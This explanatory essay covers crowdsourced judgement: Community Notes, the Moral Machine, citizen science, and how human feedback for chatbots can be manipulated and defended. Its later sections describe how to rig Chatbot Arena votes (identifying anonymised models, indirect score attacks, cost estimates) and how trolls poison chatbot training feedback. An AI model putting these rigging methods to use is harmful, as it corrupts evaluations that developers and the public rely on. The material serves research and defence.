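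As a result, the Community Writer takes up less of the volunteers' time per note. In June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes but used only 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues compare the whole system with other writers, so we can't tell how much of its success comes from the special training and how much from choosing promising posts and deleting failures. Every part of the system is also designed to win the raters' approval, so that approval is a poor independent test of whether the notes are true.

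Since February 2026, volunteers have also been able to correct AI drafts directly. In Collaborative Notes, Grok writes a draft, and contributors rate it and suggest changes in their own words. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Grok was most likely to accept factual corrections and extra context, and rarely accepted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. That is unfortunate, because AI writers tend to write unnecessary notes. Collaborative notes appeared less often than notes by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them.

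### Could bridging choose feedback for chatbots?

A developer could use the same idea to select preference data. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about immigration, 80 from one political side and 20 from the other. The larger group prefers answer A by 70 to 10, and the smaller group prefers answer B by 18 to 2. A simple count favours A by 72 to 28, and a reward model trained on the votes would learn to score A higher. Under a bridging rule, the developer would reject the pair and keep looking for an answer that both sides accept.

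This requires different people to rate the same items. Community Notes can estimate people's viewpoints because its notes average more than 80 ratings each, with many raters in common. Arena's visitors mostly write their own prompts, so two of them rarely judge the same pair of answers. Li and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts different groups' ratings. Such a model could fill the gaps, but the measured agreement would then be based partly on predicted ratings. OpenAssistant's data is more suitable than Arena's because several volunteers ranked each set of replies.

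A chatbot also has to respond, whereas Community Notes can leave a post without a note when none satisfies both sides, which is what usually happens. A chatbot trained under the same rule might learn to answer every contested question too vaguely to offend anyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when developers train hard against a reward, even a small gap in scores can shift a model strongly towards one kind of answer. Scoring inoffensive answers slightly higher could therefore make the model give them habitually.

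Bridging would make no difference for many questions, such as how to remove a wine stain, because opinions on them don't split along political lines. The method is most promising for political and moral questions, where a majority's preferences could otherwise become the chatbot's defaults.

The most direct trial so far is X's customised Grok, which only writes notes. Earlier, researchers used AI to merge several human-written notes into one with broader appeal, and tested the results on recruited participants. In a related experiment, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) kept different demographic groups' preferences separate and combined them during training. On one measure of how well models matched the groups' preferences in a ranking task, the best method averaged 0.58, while a model trained on the population's average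 preferences averaged 0.38. The two models also used different training methods, so the way of combining preferences may not explain the whole gap. Matching each group's preferences also doesn't show that the groups would accept the same answer.

X lets anyone download the Community Notes data, including the volunteers' ratings, but prohibits using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. A company that wanted to try bridging on its own chatbot would therefore probably have to recruit its own crowd.

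## Citizen science and the Moral Machine

Raters decide whether a Community Note is shown, and nobody checks their verdict against the facts. In citizen science projects, where members of the public help with research, scientists can usually check the volunteers' work. Researchers have also put moral questions about AI to a crowd of millions, but there is no equivalent way to check the answers.

### Galaxies and proteins

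Galaxy Zoo volunteers classify galaxies by shape, using images from a telescope survey. At first they mainly decided whether a galaxy was spiral, elliptical or merging with another. According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2008), about 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications of nearly a million galaxies, an average of more than 40 per galaxy.

With that many opinions, individual mistakes hardly matter. If each volunteer is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right 84% of the time, and a majority of 41 more than 99%. But if an image is too blurred to show a galaxy's spiral arms, most people will call the galaxy elliptical, and adding another thousand volunteers won't correct the mistake. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2010) used the large number of classifications both to remove individual errors and to measure subtle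 biases in how people classify galaxies.

*The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011) reports that the volunteers' classifications matched one expert catalogue 90% of the time. The published data includes weighted vote counts for each galaxy, so a researcher who needs certainty can use only the galaxies with a clear majority. A second round asked about finer details, such as central bars and the curvature of spiral arms, and collected 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies. Willett, Lintott and Bamford (2013) found in *Galaxy Zoo 2* that at least 90% agreed with those of professionals.

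Foldit, a computer game about the shapes of proteins, doesn't need a majority. It grew out of Rosetta@home, which used volunteers' computers to work out how proteins fold and showed the progress as a screen saver. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that volunteers wrote in to complain that the computer was doing a poor job and that they could do better. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* describes how Foldit players use a mouse to reshape a misfolded three-dimensional protein. The score depends on the estimated energy of the shape, because natural proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. One player with an unusual idea can therefore beat tens of thousands of others, and the score shows it immediately.

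The results also hold up outside the game. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest to fit a protein's structure to experimental data. A team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure, ahead of trained crystallographers, undergraduates and automatic programs. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reports that players have since improved structures that scientists had already worked out.

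A galaxy's shape doesn't depend on what people think, so a sharper image can show that most volunteers were wrong about it. If 70% of people say that a car should save a child instead of a pensioner, no measurement can show whether they are right. Collecting more answers still cancels out stray clicks and gives a more precise estimate of what people choose, but it can't reveal a mistake that most of them share, such as one caused by a misleading question.

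### Thirteen crashes at a time

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked what the car should do. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the lights, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* that 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million of these choices by December 2017.

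The researchers call the site a "serious game". Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session, then saw which character they had spared most often and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share these results with friends, which probably helped the site spread. The results also gave people a reason to finish the session without rewarding any particular answer.

Each dilemma set one group of one to five characters against another. A program drew the characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Two dilemmas in each session concentrated on each of six contrasts:

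- people or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or overweight
- high or low social status

The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. In the others, the program also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made about 26 million dilemmas possible.

Randomisation makes it possible to separate the effects. If the children in the pictures had always been crossing on a green light, nobody could tell whether people were sparing them for their age or for obeying the law. Because the program varied the lights independently, legality favours the young about as often as the old, and its effect averages out. The researchers could then measure the effect of age with a subtraction:

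effect of age = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared

The result was 0.49. Every choice spares one group and kills the other, so the two shares add up to 1, and a difference of 0.49 means that people spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The figure can't show how the disagreement was distributed. Everyone might have favoured the young in three dilemmas out of four, or three-quarters of people might have favoured them every time.

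The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status, and people who were crossing legally, and they had slight preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. When the researchers compared individual characters, the baby ranked first, and the last three were the dog, the criminal, and the cat, in that order.

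### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. A clustering program then grouped countries with similar results, producing three large clusters.

| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Sub-clusters for Scandinavia and for Commonwealth countries |
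| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France | Stronger preference for the young, women and the fit; weaker preference for people over pets |

The program had no information about geography or culture, so the sensible groupings suggest the answers weren't just random clicking. Other patterns support this. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries more strongly preferred to save high-status characters. These are correlations between countries, and the researchers don't claim to know the causes.

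The clusters also make a single worldwide rule harder to justify. A car programmed with the global average would favour the young more than people in the Eastern cluster tend to, and less than people in the Southern cluster do.

The visitors were not typical of their countries either. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave personal details, 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Reweighting the American answers to match the US population barely changed the order of the results.

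### From votes to a decision rule

Some of the same researchers went further and used the votes to build a system that makes the choice itself. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences, with a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of children or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
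3. Average the weights across everyone to get one summary model.
4. In an emergency, add up the weights for each possible outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total.

The researchers average the models in advance because there isn't time to run a million of them when a car is about to crash. They intended the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

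Take two imaginary voters and a choice between sparing a child with a dog and sparing two adults.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for a child | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Weight for an adult | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight for a dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for the child and dog | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Total for the two adults | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The voters disagree, and the summary model gives voter 2's answer because voter 2's preference is stronger. It would give the same answer with two voters like voter 1 and one like voter 2, because the average weight for a child would be 3.67 and the child and dog would score 4.17 to 4. Averaging therefore assumes that one person's weights measure the same thing as another's. In this model, people who always answer the same way get larger weights than people who waver, so they have more influence. They may feel more strongly, or they may just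 be following a simple rule to get through the session.

The method also assumes that people add up features one at a time. A voter who thinks that breaking the law should count against adults but never against children can't express this with one weight for legality.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 dilemmas. The summary model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging evidently loses little information from the individual models. It is less certain that the individual models describe real people well, because each was based on about 14 answers. In a simulation with only ten features and 30 answers per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time.

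The choice of voting rule matters less, because Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most common voting rules would choose the same option when used with a summary model of this kind. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the result to other ways of defining the best option, but did not resolve how to stop voters from manipulating the outcome.

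Averaging can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a simplified population of two groups, each with uniform views. If the smaller group makes up 30% of the population and the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, the paper's formula implies that the smaller group gets its way in about 26% of the disputed cases. If they disagree about five dilemmas in six, its share drops to about 13%, so the minority loses influence as its views become more distinctive. Under a majority vote on each dilemma, the smaller group would lose every disputed case.

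Those figures assume that everyone answers honestly, but the larger group can exaggerate its views to cancel out the smaller group's influence. Feffer and colleagues showed that whenever neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would remove the reason to exaggerate and give the minority its full 30%, but few people would want a random stranger to decide whom a car kills.

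The approach looks more convincing when the voters know the subject. Some of the same researchers helped 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. The results also affected these voters, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine were judging imaginary crashes.

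### When equal treatment is an option

Participants in the Moral Machine chose who should die, but had no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how this limit affected people's answers. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between saving men and saving women, while the other could also choose to treat both equally.

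Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% picked equal treatment when it was available. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. The main exception was that most people still wanted the car to save the larger number of lives.

In their reply, the Moral Machine researchers objected to the wording. The first two options referred to killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They argued that an equally accurate third option would be for the car to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but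 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status.

The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could use after a session to set how much each feature should matter. The middle position meant equal treatment. The sliders started at positions estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left them, but more than 99% of the people who saw them moved at least one. The data covers the 585,531 people who did.

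On the sliders, people still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, even though the same people had tended to spare high-status characters in the dilemmas. The researchers concede that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

Two results now look fairly secure. People want a car to save more lives whichever way researchers ask, and they reject distinctions by status when they can say so directly. Preferences about age remain unsettled, because most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality while the slider users favoured the young. The two groups differed in other ways too. Bigman and Gray recruited samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, whereas the slider users had chosen to visit the site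 and had just made 13 life-and-death choices.

Even if a large majority favors equality, a car's designers still have to decide what equal treatment means. Paulo and co-authors, including Bigman, point out that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, and they propose impartiality instead. For instance, a car that tosses a coin and a car that always stays on course both ignore age, but they would kill different people.

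A developer who collects preferences about a chatbot's answers faces a similar decision about whether to allow ties. The image-labelling game in Armchair Commander dropped them because some players chose a tie every time. Dropping ties is reasonable when one image clearly fits the prompt better, but on a moral question, a person's refusal to choose may be the most important part of their response.

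### The same question a week later

If people's moral choices express settled views, people should give the same answer to the same question a week later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Six to eight days later, the same people judged the dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. About half of the ratings moved by at least one point on a seven-point scale. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person had switched sides, with a range of 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

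A change of mind isn't always a fault, since some people may have found a good reason to switch on reflection. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, made this explanation less likely by repeating the same questions more often. Their paid participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients across the sessions, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the details. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

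In the second study, people almost never changed their answers when one patient had an obviously stronger case. In one of the harder pairs, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Across all sessions, participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time. On average, each person departed from their own usual answer about one time in seven. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs consistently every time.

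Participants' inconsistent answers don't seem to come from carelessness, because they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for this pair. They were most inconsistent when the two patients were nearly equal by the participants' own priorities. Some participants may have been indifferent and picked either patient, although Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients would be unlikely to feel indifferent about the choice.

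The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person came from the modelling, because even models fitted to a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 89% of the time. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which probably made them more accurate, but a single session is still an unreliable measure of what one person thinks.

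This matters less for the Moral Machine's overall results, because random wavering by millions of people mostly cancels out and can't explain a preference as strong as the one for saving more lives. It is a bigger problem for Noothigattu and colleagues' models, which rely on one short session from a typical visitor. It also matters for an AI system meant to follow one person's values, since there is no crowd to average over. The Moral Machine's data can't show how often visitors would have changed their minds, because with 26 million possible dilemmas, almost nobody saw the same one twice.

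### Germany's rules and the crowd's preferences

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published its rules in 2017, while the Moral Machine was still collecting votes. The commission agreed with the crowd that a car should put human life before animal life. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, a choice the crowd strongly supported. It prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, although the crowd strongly preferred to save the young.

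Awad and colleagues write that policymakers "should not embrace our data as the final word" on what society prefers, and that public opinion need not be the main basis for policy. They don't conclude that the commission was wrong, but they argue that governments should still know what the public thinks. A government that gives children no special protection will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. People who find the rules unacceptable may also refuse to buy the cars, which would delay any safety benefit.

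This is a sound defence of the survey. A legislator can learn that people want to protect children and that many choose equal treatment when it is available, then weigh both findings against the principle that every life has the same worth. The defence is weaker for the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the same answers. Their summary model has a weight for each type of character, including male and female executives and homeless people, and would apply those weights in a real crash unless someone removed them. The researchers question whether gender and profession should help decide who lives. They suggest adding ethical and legal principles that would take priority over the crowd's preferences, though someone other than the crowd would have to choose those principles.

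## Trolls, bots and coordinated voting

Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie about whom a car should spare, because no carmaker was set to follow their answers. People have more reason to fake votes that rank commercial products or train a chatbot, and some people distort the results unintentionally. Bad input has four main sources.

| Source | What they want | Traces they leave |
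|---|---|---|
| Careless voters | Free answers, or to get the vote over with | Very quick votes or the same choice every time, but often nothing that differs from unusual taste |
| Individual trolls | Amusement, or to see the system misbehave | Repeated bad contributions from one account |
| Organised groups | To help a cause or a favourite | Many people voting alike or asking similar questions within a short time |
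| Interested parties with automated votes | Money or publicity | Linked accounts, and votes that keep helping the same model |

Developers have an obvious motive to automate votes, because a high place on a leaderboard is good advertising. People who bet on the rankings have a motive too. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by the bot-detection company Castle, describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The bet pays out according to which company leads Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* gives the rules of a shorter-term bet that also relied on the leaderboard, with alphabetical order as the final tiebreaker.

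A gambler who uses fake votes to win a bet only needs them to be counted until the bet settles. In June 2026 a song briefly reached the top of Spotify's US chart. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams it considered artificial and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting site Kalshi had already settled a bet on the original chart. Castle says there is no public proof that the streams and the bet were connected.

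### Careless votes and honest disagreement

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voting matters. They took about 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, replaced some with random ones, recalculated the ranking and followed three of the 64 models. With 1% random votes, none of the three moved more than two places. With 10%, one rose five places, one fell five and the other did not move.

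Random votes pull every win rate towards 50% without favouring any model. If a model would win 64% of its battles against another and a tenth of the votes are random, it wins about 62.6%, and their rating gap shrinks from 100 points to about 90. Because all the gaps shrink, the order changes mainly by chance, among models with close scores or few votes. The three test models together appeared in less than 10% of the data. The same share of careless voters would probably do less damage on a leaderboard with millions of votes, though Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody knows the actual share.

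Deliberate votes changed the rankings more. The researchers used 10% of the votes to promote each of three models, one at a time. Each model climbed at least four places, and one climbed about ten.

An operator might try to remove careless votes by discarding those that other people disagree with. To see whether this would work, Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were keen, had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They judged four pairs of models on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is complete agreement, the highest of the 20 results was 27, and five were below zero.

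A filter based on agreement would therefore have thrown out careful judgements. It would also have missed trolls who stuck to subjective questions, where nobody expects agreement. Zhao and colleagues think it may work better to judge voters than individual votes, by checking whether a person's overall ranking of the models resembles other people's. That requires many votes from the same person, so it can't help with visitors who vote only once or twice.

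### Rigging an offline copy of the arena

Two teams published studies in 2025 of what it would take to rig Chatbot Arena. Both teams used offline copies of the platform, built from about 1.7 million real votes, and had warned its operators in 2024.

The site hides the models' names, so an attacker first has to work out which model wrote each answer. Researchers at Google and four universities found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that this was easy. Models have recognisable habits of wording, and a simple program could use answers to well-chosen questions to identify most of the 22 models tested with more than 95% accuracy. The simulated attacker voted for a chosen model whenever it seemed to be present and skipped all other battles. The researchers estimated that changing the leaderboard would take roughly a thousand votes, although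 the number varied a lot with the models involved.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers waste most of their effort if they skip every battle that doesn't include the model they want to promote. With more than 190 models on the site, a given model appears in only about 1% of battles. But the Bradley-Terry calculation uses indirect evidence, so every vote slightly changes every score. Suppose model R is just ahead of model T, and R owes much of its score to victories over model B. A vote against B lowers B's score, which makes R's victories over B count for less. R's score then falls, and T may overtake it even though neither model took part in the battle.

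In the main test, Min and colleagues added 20,000 rigged votes. Voting only in the chosen model's battles raised the model four places on average, while voting in every battle raised it about ten. The model gained five or six places even when it never appeared in the new battles. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes from other people reduced the gains by only about one place.

The two studies count votes differently, so their headline figures are hard to compare. An attacker who skips most battles casts few votes but still has to enter a prompt and read the answers in every battle.

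| Simulated change | Where the attacker votes | Votes cast | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | Only the chosen model's battles | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | Only the chosen model's battles | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | Only the chosen model's battles | 381 | 24,000 |
| Up about ten places | Every battle | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Min and colleagues say that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking. That is plausible where scores are close, since Huang and colleagues changed which model ranked first in a smaller dataset by deleting two votes. But several of the tests with 20,000 votes started with a model in about 92nd place out of 129, and moving up ten places from there is much easier than reaching the top.

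Leaderboards with more votes are harder to manipulate. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried similar tactics on about 100,000 votes for 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes could often raise a model by two or three places, and they found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard had more than nine million votes in November 2026, so the same change there would take up to about 185,000 manipulated votes. Arena's code and search leaderboards are easier targets because they have far fewer votes.

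New models are vulnerable on any leaderboard, because they have few votes and the platform shows them more often. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes when it led Arena's text leaderboard. If a model with that many votes had won 60% of its battles against average opponents, 200 fake wins would add about 13 points to its score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy from April 2026, gives some protection. If a model was tested under a codename before its release, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

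An organised group could also move a ranking using only honest votes. Its members would ask only the kinds of question that suit their favourite model, then vote for whichever answer they thought was better. A filter that looks for dishonest votes can't detect this. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, this tactic raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 such prompts could have an effect.

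Fleisig and colleagues explain that the Bradley-Terry model behaves like the Borda count, a voting system in which candidates get more points the higher each voter ranks them. Voters can help their favorite candidate by ranking a strong rival near the bottom. A political scientist has documented such tactics working in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections. They seem to work much less well in Nauru, which uses a version that gives most of the points to voters' top choices. Fleisig and colleagues built a similar weighting for arenas, but they have tested it only against developers who submit extra models, not against rigged votes.

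### What defences add to the cost

*Exploring and Mitigating* gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of recognising the model

With no defences, an attacker would need only one account and pay almost nothing per action. The attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. Rigging Chatbot Arena would have cost more because it already had bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare, limits on each user's activity, and checks for malicious users. It also discarded votes where a model had revealed its name. After the researchers' warning, the platform began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. Two of Arena's founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, co-wrote the paper, so the researchers knew the defences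 well but were not independent of the company.

Prompt limits and logins together make an attack harder. If each account could enter 50 prompts a day, an attacker would need 900 accounts for one day, or 30 accounts for a month, to complete the 45,000 battles needed to move a model from second to first. The attacker would also need an email address or phone number for each account.

Ignoring repeated prompts could make an attack more expensive. The researchers estimate that preparing to recognise a model's answer to a new question costs about $2.20. For 45,000 battles, that is $99,000, compared with $440 without the defence. The real increase may be much smaller, because Min and colleagues found that their program still recognised models' answers to questions it had not been trained on. A developer promoting its own model could also avoid needing such a program by recording what the model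 writes.

Operators can also compare each person's votes with what the current scores predict. In simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't matter to them, but not those who copied the public ranking. One proposed defense is to publish slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. Larger changes to the scores made copiers easier to detect, but also showed honest readers the models in the wrong order.

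Operators have to decide how much to reveal about these checks. LMSYS (2024) promised in its Chatbot Arena policy to publish its method of identifying anomalous users. Arena's April 2026 policy covers how models get onto the leaderboard but not how the company screens voters. Secrecy makes it harder to evade the checks, but outsiders then can't tell how many honest voters the checks exclude.

None of these studies documents a real attack on Arena's rankings, and Chatbot Arena stated in the 2025 paper that it was not aware of any attempts. The closest was a test by Zhao and colleagues on 13 October 2024. Their program got past Cloudflare and reCAPTCHA, sent 100 prompts to the live site and voted. It voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking.

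A lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a careful campaign would look like ordinary voting. Fake votes are common elsewhere. According to Castle, Reddit said in July 2026 that it was revoking nearly two million a day. Castle adds that the studies can't show what rigging Arena would cost today.

### Helpers and trolls

Trolls can also do harm by influencing what a chatbot learns or repeats. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

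In August 2022, Meta released a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. Visitors could give each message a thumbs up or down and say what was wrong with it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. Meta retrained the chatbot in large batches instead of after every conversation, so the researchers could clean the data first.

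They called well-meaning users "helpers" and the rest "trolls". Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to tell them apart. The most successful method works like this:

1. Divide the users' labels into several parts, and train a model on all but one part.
2. Have the model predict the labels in the remaining part, then repeat until every label has a prediction.
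3. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and remove users who disagree too often.
4. Among the remaining users, remove individual labels that disagree with the predictions.

Suppose two users each label ten messages as safe or abusive. If eight of the first user's labels differ from the model's, the method removes all ten. If two of the second user's labels differ, it removes those two and keeps the rest. A single odd label could be a mistake or a difference of opinion, but eight from the same person suggest a troll.

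The researchers tested this on real messages with simulated users. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe. The table shows how often the final model misclassified new messages.

| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
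| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove exactly the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked much better than removing either alone, because most trolls also gave some correct labels. But all three filters made results worse with gaslight trolls, which Ju and colleagues consider realistic. They suspect this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such subtle abuse from which the model could learn the difference.

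The gain on BlenderBot 3's real feedback was much smaller. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, estimated that about 30% of visitors tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. A reward model trained on 94,428 of the visitors' thumbs up and down classified 80.7% of test messages correctly. Removing users whose feedback looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%, and adding the cleaned feedback raised this only to 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworkers, because it counted their unanimous judgements as the right answers.

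People who were rude to the chatbot often gave honest feedback. Crowdworkers agreed with 92% of the thumbs up from ordinary conversations and 81% of those from hostile ones. Discarding all feedback from abusive visitors would have removed a lot of useful data. Xu and colleagues used both kinds of feedback to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, up from 85.3% for the original.

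OpenAssistant relied more on human moderators, but it had few of them for its thousands of contributors. It gave them a "Trollboard" that ranked contributors by the negative labels, reports and downvotes their contributions had received from other volunteers. Moderators could start at the top, look through a person's whole record and delete one message or all of them. A hostile group could still push an honest contributor up the list by reporting them repeatedly, but a moderator would see the messages before deciding. The Trollboard was better at exposing people who wrote bad messages than people who gave good messages low ratings, since ratings attract fewer complaints.

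### Limiting one person's influence

Another approach is to combine judgements so that no single person can change the result much, which doesn't require identifying trolls. Tournesol, a non-profit platform, does this. Its volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which should be recommended more. The platform first scores videos separately for each contributor, using only that person's comparisons. It then combines these scores for each video, so making more comparisons doesn't give anyone extra votes on a video.

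How a platform combines the scores matters a great deal. Suppose five people give a video 60, 62, 65, 68 and 70, and then trolls add their own scores.

| Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest people | 65 | 65 |
| Plus one troll who gives 0 | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| Plus two trolls who give 0 | 46.4 | 62 |
| Plus one troll who gives −1,000 | −112.5 | 63.5 |

If the scale has no limit, one troll could move the mean to any value, because the mean depends on how extreme each score is. The median depends only on the order of the scores, so a troll who gives −1,000 has the same effect on it as one who gives 0.

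A median offers less protection when a video has few scores. If one person gives it 10 and another gives it 90, a third can put the median anywhere between them. Tournesol therefore uses a modified median that starts at a neutral score of zero and needs evidence to move away from it. In simplified form, it picks the score z that makes this total as small as possible:

z² / (2L) + the sum of the distances between z and each person's score

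L is the furthest that one person can move the result. If L is 10 and one person gives a video 80, its score is 10. If two people give it 80, its score is 20, and it takes eight to bring it to 80. The disadvantage is that good videos with few viewers stay close to neutral.

Using a median limits each account's influence, but someone with 100 accounts would still have 100 times as much influence as someone with one. Tournesol therefore gives more weight to accounts that have an email address from a trusted organisation or that trusted contributors vouch for. A median also doesn't protect a minority from a majority. If 60% of people give a video 90 and 40% give it 10, the median is 90, whereas the Community Notes formula would mark the video down for dividing people so sharply.

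### When honest people look like trolls

Almost every defence also shuts out some honest people. The entry requirements for Community Notes exclude people who have just joined X or don't want to give it their phone number. The French arena compar:IA avoids this by not requiring an account, but that makes it hard to spot someone who votes repeatedly. *Exploring and Mitigating* also warns that people may use an arena differently when they have to log in, because they no longer feel anonymous. Someone might ask a chatbot about an embarrassing illness anonymously but not from an account in their own name.

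Filtering out unexpected votes affects minorities more directly. Min and colleagues tested a rule that discards a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning. Rigged votes still raised a model by six or seven places, compared with about ten without the rule. The rule would also discard many honest votes. If 75% of people prefer model X to model Y, it discards every vote from the other 25%, and the remaining votes make it look as if everyone prefers X. An established ranking would also be hard to correct, because votes that contradict the ranking would never count.

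The best filter in Ju and colleagues' main test caught 83% of the bad labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were bad. Throwing away good labels may be acceptable when there are plenty more, but in a language with five contributors, the filter could remove most of what one of them wrote.

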